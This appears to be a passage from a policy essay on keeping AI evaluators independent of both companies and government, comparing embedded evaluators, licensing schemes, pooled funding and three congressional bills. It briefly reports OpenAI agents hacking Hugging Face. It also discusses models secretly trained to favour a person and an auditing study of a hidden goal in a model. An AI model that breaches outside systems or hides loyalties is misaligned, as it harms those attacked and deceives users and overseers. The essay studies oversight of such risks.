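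METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Kalkar and colleagues warn that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. They also fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will become normal and that evaluators will study mainly what developers want to know.

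Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to keep editorial control. They discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but not hide that the evaluation took place. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a company could use it whenever the findings were bad, and they conclude that evaluators need a guarantee against blocked publication. Evaluators who stay a long time may also grow friendly with the people they assess. Rotating them helps, although each replacement has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

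Embedded evaluators can also become tied to the state. The same paper proposes that they eventually report very serious, unresolved problems to a government body, largely without redactions. This is a reasonable last resort, because a government that can act on a warning may prevent a disaster. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the task force began to judge which auditors were acceptable, evaluators would have to please both the company and the White House.

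### Licensed verifiers and pooled money

Some US states want to license independent verification organisations. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency approve evaluators with suitable expertise, independence and methods, but does not require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that a bill in Ohio would let the attorney general revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. None of these measures emphasises independence from the state as much as independence from the industry, although Ohio's attorney general is an elected politician who might dislike a verifier's report.

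Kalkar and colleagues would also stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. To avoid this, one body would decide which AI verifiers were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from AI companies, choose a verifier for each assessment and pay it. Part of the fund would pay for retests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

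The pooled fund would protect a verifier's freedom to reach its own findings, since a company that disliked the result couldn't take its business elsewhere. It would do less to protect the freedom to choose what to check or to publish the results. Lawmakers would decide which risks needed checking. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, while the full report would go to the company, the licensing body, and sometimes a regulator or court. A verifier might therefore find a danger and be unable to publish the evidence.

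The pool could also fail if politicians controlled the people who ran it. Kalkar and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues take ideas from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees American auditors and gets most of its money from compulsory fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and can remove them. It dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, and in 2025 the commission's new chairman asked the next head to resign. Both leaders lost their posts within months of a new president taking office, despite the board's secure funding.

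Kalkar and colleagues note that the licensing body need not be part of government, and that insulating it from politics may be wise. They also cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the funders and of each other. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked Harvard research that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. An AI version could combine company fees with public money, so that each funder would have a reason to object if the other interfered.

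### Public criteria for trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An evaluator could then see why it had been refused, and officials would find it harder to drop a critic without explanation. Publishing the criteria would have few drawbacks, although adversaries might learn from them what sort of organisation to infiltrate.

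The federation wants the criteria to depend on an organisation's function. The criteria would protect evaluators only if they included a function such as independent testing, and if the government had to justify refusing an organisation that met them. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision on covered models, even if outside research centres assessed the models first.

### An evaluator under Congress

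The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch. The foundation uses "secret loyalty" to mean that a developer has trained a model to favour a particular person or organisation whenever it has the chance. Executive agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but much less to look for loyalty to the president. They also buy AI systems, grant export licences for chips and enforce antitrust law, so a developer might guess what officials wanted without being told.

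The foundation proposes that Congress place the evaluator either in its own audit office, the GAO, or in a new body. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish its results where possible. It could examine the executive's mistakes without fear that the agency it criticised would cut its budget. The costs would include secure offices, salaries high enough to attract AI specialists and some duplication of work executive agencies already do.

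Congress can punish an evaluator too. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after some Republicans complained for years that the office was biased. An office in Congress also has trouble getting information from the executive branch. GAO sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002. An AI evaluator would need a clear legal right to the models and test results, and a budget that Congress sets for several years at a time.

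The foundation suggests that nonprofits start testing commercial models for secret loyalties now, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. If AI companies got used to such tests and an administration later asked the companies to shut the evaluators out, the public would be more likely to notice.

### Three proposals in Congress

In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for mandatory, independent audits and said that the government, not AI companies, should set safety standards. That month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Both were mainly worried about companies checking their own work.

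By early December there were three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ on who would do the testing, and therefore on who could pressure the testers. The table's answers on payment and silencing are partly inferences from how each scheme would work.

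| Question | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who appoints or approves them? | A Commerce Department official | Probably the new Commerce regulator | The government |
| Who pays them? | Probably the developers | Probably the developers | Probably taxpayers |
| Who could silence them? | The licensing official, or a developer through its contract | The regulator, or a developer through its contract | Their superiors |

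The FRONTIER entry on approval comes from the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary to write the rules and to license and oversee verifiers, which would assess large developers every six months. The under secretary, whose boss the president can fire at will, could therefore revoke a verifier's licence.

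MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A company's ability to sell its main product might then depend on a verifier's report, which would give the company and any official with a stake in the decision more reason to press for a particular result.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, partly because government evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, but it offers the least protection against state capture. Celeste Maloy, one of SAFE's sponsors, promised "an outside set of eyes" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Although they would be outside the company, the evaluators would work for the government, and officials could stop them from publishing, as happened in June when officials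 told CAISI to stop. The sponsors were still inviting comments on the text, so they could add a duty to publish.

SAFE's approach has advantages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. This argument is convincing if independence means independence from companies. A government team would also be paid by Congress rather than by the firms it tested.

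Congress could improve any of the three proposals by requiring evaluators to publish their findings by a fixed date, except for specified kinds of secret information. It could also require written reasons and a court hearing before an official could revoke a licence. Protecting government evaluators from dismissal would be harder, because the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect executive officials from removal.

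### Secret knowledge and licences

Evaluators' access affects which dangers they can find. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Security officials can object that independent evaluators without access to secrets will miss dangers, but the successful teams needed the developer's files rather than government secrets, and an embedded evaluator could get those files without a clearance.

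When testing for a danger requires secret knowledge, outsiders could write the testing software and let cleared staff run it on secret tasks. The agency would release only the scores. It could also run an open test and its secret test on the same ten models and publish how closely the two rankings agreed. Outsiders could rely more on the open test if the rankings agreed well, but a mismatch would show that it was missing something. An independent auditor with a clearance could check that the agency reported the comparison honestly.

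Licensing carries a different risk, because an official who can license evaluators or models can also deny them a license. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, then gave the go-ahead for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn this practice into law. That might be an improvement if the law required public criteria and let companies challenge a refusal in court, which is difficult when the request is informal. But the law would also give every later administration the same power.

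An official might be able to punish an evaluator without revoking its licence, by delaying a renewal decision until the evaluator ran short of money. Congress could prevent this by requiring licences to renew automatically unless the regulator gave written reasons within 60 days. States might also offer some protection, because none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. California could keep approving an evaluator that the federal government had rejected, but under California's current law AI companies could still refuse to work with that evaluator.
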